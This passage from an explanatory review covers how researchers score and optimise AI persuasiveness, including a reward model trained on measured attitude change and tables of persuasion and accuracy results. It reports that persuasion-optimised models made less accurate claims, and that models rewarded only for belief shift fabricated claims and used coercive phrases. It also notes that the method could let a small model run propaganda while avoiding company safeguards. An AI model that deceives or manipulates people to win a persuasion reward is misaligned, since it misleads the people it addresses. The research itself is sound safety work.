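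The models that Rescala and colleagues tested agreed little with one another when predicting voters' positions before a debate, with a κ below 0.2 for most pairs. A simple regression trained to combine the models' answers predicted positions after the debate correctly 46.9% of the time, compared with 44.4% for GPT-4 alone. The 95% interval for the combination ran from 41% to 53%, so it may not have been better than GPT-4, and any gain would partly come from training on voters' real answers.

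### What a fair test would need

A fair test would change one part of the prompt at a time and use the same texts and people throughout. If one version of the prompt included a person's starting belief, every version should. Researchers could then measure how much better each judge's scores predicted attitude change than the starting belief alone did.

Without such a test, the evidence that prompting helps is limited. Changing the viewpoint has clearly changed the direction of models' errors, and asking for a prediction has produced some information about belief change, though much of it may come from the starting belief. Adding personas produced the clearest improvement in telling success from failure, a gain of 6.4 percentage points. Those personas came from individual posters' writing, which an evaluator usually won't have when judging a message for a general audience.

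## Scorers trained on measured attitude change

A prompted judge model relies on what it learned about persuasion in its general training. Researchers can instead train a scorer on conversations in which they measured how much each person's attitude changed. Hackenburg and colleagues did this in their 2025 conversation experiments, which covered 19 language models and 707 political positions. One position was that Britain should reach net-zero carbon emissions by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing become more expensive. The experiments involved 42,357 different people, some of whom are counted more than once in the total of 76,977 participants.

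### Training the reward model

The scorer was a reward model trained on attitude change instead of people's choices between answers. The researchers built it by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations from the first experiment. Before and after each conversation, participants had answered the same three questions about the issue on a scale from 0 to 100.

The researchers turned each conversation into several training examples by cutting it off after each turn. A three-turn conversation gave one example with only the first turn, one with the first two and one with all three. This taught the model to predict the final effect of a conversation that was still under way.

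For every example, the model also learned to predict whether the participant had given the latest message a thumbs-up, what the participant would write next, and how they would rate the conversation on qualities such as enjoyment and strength of argument. These extra tasks were meant to reduce overfitting, in which a model learns quirks of its training data that don't help with new cases.

In the second and third experiments, the reward model selected replies during live conversations. Each time a participant wrote something, the persuader drafted 12 replies (20 in the third experiment), and the participant received only the one that the reward model predicted would have the largest effect.

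### Why choosing replies by score tests the scorer

When GPT-4o predicted belief changes without special training, much of its apparent success may have come from knowing each person's starting belief. A reward model can't get the same advantage when it chooses between drafts, because all the drafts are for the same person at the same point in the conversation.

The researchers also randomly assigned some participants to get replies chosen by the reward model. If its scores were unrelated to persuasion, the chosen drafts would be no more persuasive on average than the others, and the two groups' average attitudes would differ only by chance. A reliable gain therefore shows that the scores help predict attitude change.

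The table shows how far each persuader changed attitudes compared with a control group, in percentage points.

| Persuader | Experiment | Without reward model | With reward model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 5.93 | 8.97 | 3.04 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2 | 7.64 | 9.76 | 2.12 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2 | 8.38 | 8.09 | −0.29 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 2 | 8.55 | 8.40 | −0.15 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2 | 11.44 | 11.50 | 0.06 |
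| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 3 | 8.62 | 8.89 | 0.27 |
| Grok 3 | 3 | 9.05 | 9.66 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4.5 | 3 | 10.51 | 11.78 | 1.27 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 3 | 11.76 | 12.74 | 0.98 |

The two Llama models gained an average of 2.32 points, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. The commercial models gained nothing on average in the second experiment and 0.80 points in the third. These results are compatible, because the second experiment had far fewer participants for these models and its 95% interval, from −1.05 to 0.88, includes 0.80.

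Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the commercial models gained less because their drafts were more alike, which left the reward model less to choose from. The reward model's unfamiliarity with their writing is a less likely explanation, because many of the training conversations used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, yet it hardly gained.

All the drafts for a given reply also followed the same instructions, such as telling stories or giving facts. The researchers expect that a reward model could do better by choosing between drafts written under different instructions.

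### What the gain reveals about the scorer's accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues did not publish a correlation between the reward model's predictions and attitude change in new conversations. The gain gives only a rough idea of it. If the drafts' true effects are normally distributed, the expected gain from one reply is

gain = r × s × m

where r is the correlation between the scores and the drafts' true effects, s is the standard deviation of those effects, and m is how far the best of several random draws typically lies above the average. For 12 drafts, m is about 1.63 standard deviations, and for 20 it is about 1.87.

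Conversations lasted about seven turns. If each reply contributed equally to the 2.32 points, the gain per reply was about 0.33 points, and r × s was about 0.20. That product could come from a correlation (r) of 0.2 and a standard deviation of the drafts' effects (s) of 1 point, or from a correlation of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.25 points. The experiment shows that the correlation is above zero but not how high it is.

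### Why imitating successful conversations worked less well

The researchers also trained the Llama models to imitate 9,270 especially persuasive conversations. They selected conversations after which participants' attitudes were much more favourable than predicted from their initial attitudes, demographic details and the issue. This training added only 0.26 points, which could easily be due to chance.

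Noise may be the reason. Each conversation had one participant, so many of the selected conversations may have been ordinary ones with people who were unusually easy to persuade. The reward model also learned from unsuccessful conversations, so it had a better chance of distinguishing what persuaded people from what merely happened in a successful conversation.

Training a model to imitate persuasive text has worked elsewhere. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), a model trained on conspiracy material produced an average attitude change of 0.103, and a version trained further on persuasive text produced 0.178. The paper found no support for its other hypotheses, and suggests that training a model towards the preferred of two answers may not directly increase attitude change.

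### Counting facts

Hackenburg and colleagues also examined a much simpler measure, the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation. GPT-4o found 466,769 such claims in about 91,000 conversations. On a sample of 198 messages, its counts correlated at 0.87 with the average of two professional fact-checkers' counts.

In the third experiment, the researchers randomly gave each persuader one of eight sets of instructions, so they compared the average number of claims under each set with participants' average support afterwards.

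| Instructions to the persuader | Claims per conversation | Average support afterwards (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Give facts and evidence | 21.8 | 74.5 |
| Argue as in a debate | 12.8 | 72.8 |
| Choose from all the strategies | 12.4 | 73.6 |
| Show that other people agree | 12.0 | 70.8 |
| Tell stories | 6.9 | 70.9 |
| Be as persuasive as possible | 4.3 | 71.7 |
| Listen first, then argue | 2.4 | 68.2 |
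| Appeal to the person's moral values | 2.1 | 69.9 |

Across all the experiments, the number of claims and support correlated at 0.77 after a correction for noise, and each extra claim was associated with 0.30 points more support. The correlation is very uncertain (95% interval 0.09 to 0.99) because there were only eight sets of instructions. It is also a correlation between averages, so it isn't comparable with the 0.137 that Shen and colleagues found for single conversations.

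A separate analysis covered every combination of model, instructions, training and personal information. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion between these combinations, and 75% among the commercial models.

This doesn't prove that the claims themselves changed people's minds, because the instructions also affected tone, length and how many questions the persuader asked. The table also includes an exception, in which persuaders told to show that other people agreed made almost three times as many claims as those with the basic instruction, but left participants slightly less supportive.

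The reward model probably rewarded more than the number of claims. Its choices added 1.15 claims per conversation for the Llama models. At 0.30 points per claim, that would account for only about 0.35 of the 2.32 points gained. The rest might come from choosing more relevant claims, or from qualities unrelated to facts.

### More persuasion and less accuracy

Another GPT-4o model, with access to web search, rated each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted claims scoring above 50 as accurate. Its ratings correlated at 0.84 with the fact-checkers' ratings. Overall, 81% of claims were accurate, but several changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

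| Change | Effect on persuasion (points) | Effect on share of accurate claims (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, Llama models | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Imitation training, Llama models | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |

Instructions to give facts also lowered accuracy. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time with these instructions and 78% with others. *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary by the UK's AI Security Institute, suggests that models may run out of reliable facts when they make many claims.

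False claims don't seem to explain why people were persuaded. When the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to use made-up information, its persuasiveness fell by 0.73 points, a difference that could be due to chance. But the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test of whether false claims persuade people. In Anthropic's 2024 study, however, arguments were most persuasive when the models could invent facts.

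The researchers also trained a program to predict attitude change from the experimental conditions alone, without reading the conversations. They used it to pick the 500 conversations with the highest predicted persuasiveness. These changed attitudes by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 on average, and 30% of their claims were inaccurate, compared with 16%. Any scorer that reads the text should have to beat this kind of program, since the model and its instructions alone already predict a good deal.

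Newer models may not have the same problem with accuracy. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a chatbot made almost three times as many claims per message as the average in the 2025 experiments, and 95.7% of its claims were accurate. That study tested only one model.

### No general benefit from facts in newer models

If facts reliably made models more persuasive, an evaluator could score persuasiveness simply by counting claims. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* tested the same instructions to give facts in both of its experiments, comparing them with a plain request to persuade. The chatbots argued about the minimum wage and college tuition for illegal immigrants.

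The figures below are increases in the share of people who agreed with the chatbot's position, in percentage points.

| Model | Plain request | Instructions to give facts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 | 19.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 | 18.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 |
| Grok 4 (first experiment) | 14.8 | 15.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
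| Grok 4 (second experiment) | 10.4 | 13.7 |

The instructions had no overall benefit in either experiment. They seem to have helped Claude and Grok slightly, although the gains in the first experiment were small enough to be due to chance. The drops for GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 were much larger.

The researchers also had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 conversations from 1 to 5 for each of ten persuasion strategies. Ratings for sources, evidence and numbers had almost no relation to attitude change. Each extra rating point was associated with a change of 0.007 on a five-point attitude scale, with a 95% interval from −0.013 to 0.026. Even at the top of that interval, going from the lowest rating to the highest would correspond to an attitude change of only about 2.6% of the scale.

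Calls to action, such as suggesting that someone sign a petition, had the strongest positive relation, at 0.379 per rating point. GPT-5 used them unusually often when given the plain request. Rebutting the person's arguments had a strong negative relation (−0.334). As with the manipulative cues in the Google DeepMind study, these relations may not be causal, because chatbots may have chosen strategies based on how receptive people already were.

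Differences between the models probably explain part of the conflict with the 2025 results. The choice of issues could also matter, since many participants may already have known the main facts about the minimum wage, whereas the 2025 experiments included hundreds of less familiar questions. Either way, a scorer that had learned to favour replies full of facts might select the less persuasive of GPT-5's drafts.

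### New topics, people and persuaders

The 2025 experiments provide some evidence that a trained scorer can work for new persuaders. GPT-4.5 and the March 2025 version of GPT-4o did not take part in the training conversations, but both gained about a point in the third experiment.

There is much less evidence about new topics and people. The second and third experiments used the same set of 697 positions as most of the training conversations. All participants were British adults from the same survey platform, and some had taken part in the first experiment. A fairer test would leave some topics out of the training data, or recruit people in another country.

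A scorer trained on attitude change may also fail to predict what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), instructions to give information were among the most effective for changing attitudes but the least effective for changing behaviour. How much people said they had learned correlated at 0.85 with attitude change and at −0.16 with behaviour change. The reported significance levels imply that these correlations are based on only about eight data points, so the correlation with behaviour change could plausibly be anywhere from −0.8 to 0.6.

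Researchers still need human participants to check a trained scorer. The margins of error in the 2025 experiments imply that final attitudes vary by about 16 points among people who started with the same view. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 2.3 points, an experiment would need about 1,500 participants. Detecting a gain of 0.8 points, like the one for commercial models, would take about 12,500.

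Information about the participant did little to improve the scorer. For the commercial models in the third experiment, personal details raised the effect of the replies chosen by the reward model by 0.35 points, an increase that could be due to chance.

Moore and colleagues offer a more structured alternative, a simulated reader that updates a map of a person's beliefs after each message. They call its small advantage over a prompted model a pilot signal and warn that building such a map for every topic may be impractical.

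### Better scorers make persuasion easier to optimise

The experiment showed that the reward model worked and how it could be used to persuade people. With its help, Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, changed attitudes by 8.97 points, slightly more than GPT-4o did on its own (8.55). Someone running a propaganda campaign could use the same method and could avoid the safeguards that companies build into their largest models.

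Choosing between drafts is also a mild form of optimisation, because it leaves the persuader unchanged. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) went further and trained persuaders with rewards that depended only on how far a simulated listener's belief shifted. With a stubborn listener, the shift rose from 0.37 to 0.86 for one model. Fabricated claims rose from about one per conversation to more than six, and the persuaders began to use coercive phrases such as "I urge you to update your belief".

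The results show that a reward for belief change alone gives a persuader no reason to be truthful. Because those listeners were language models, the results don't show that the made-up claims would have persuaded people. Moore and colleagues recommend that anyone who optimises a persuader against a simulated listener also limit the strategies it may use, keep people involved and test it for deception. A developer could apply the first recommendation to a reward model by discarding drafts with inaccurate claims before scoring the rest, though nobody appears to have measured how much of the gain would remain.

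Restricting access to the training data would hinder misuse, but it would also make the scorer harder to check. Hackenburg and colleagues published their analysis code and aggregated data but kept the raw conversations private to protect participants. Researchers who want to train a similar scorer, or find out what kinds of messages this one rates highly, may have to collect thousands of conversations themselves.
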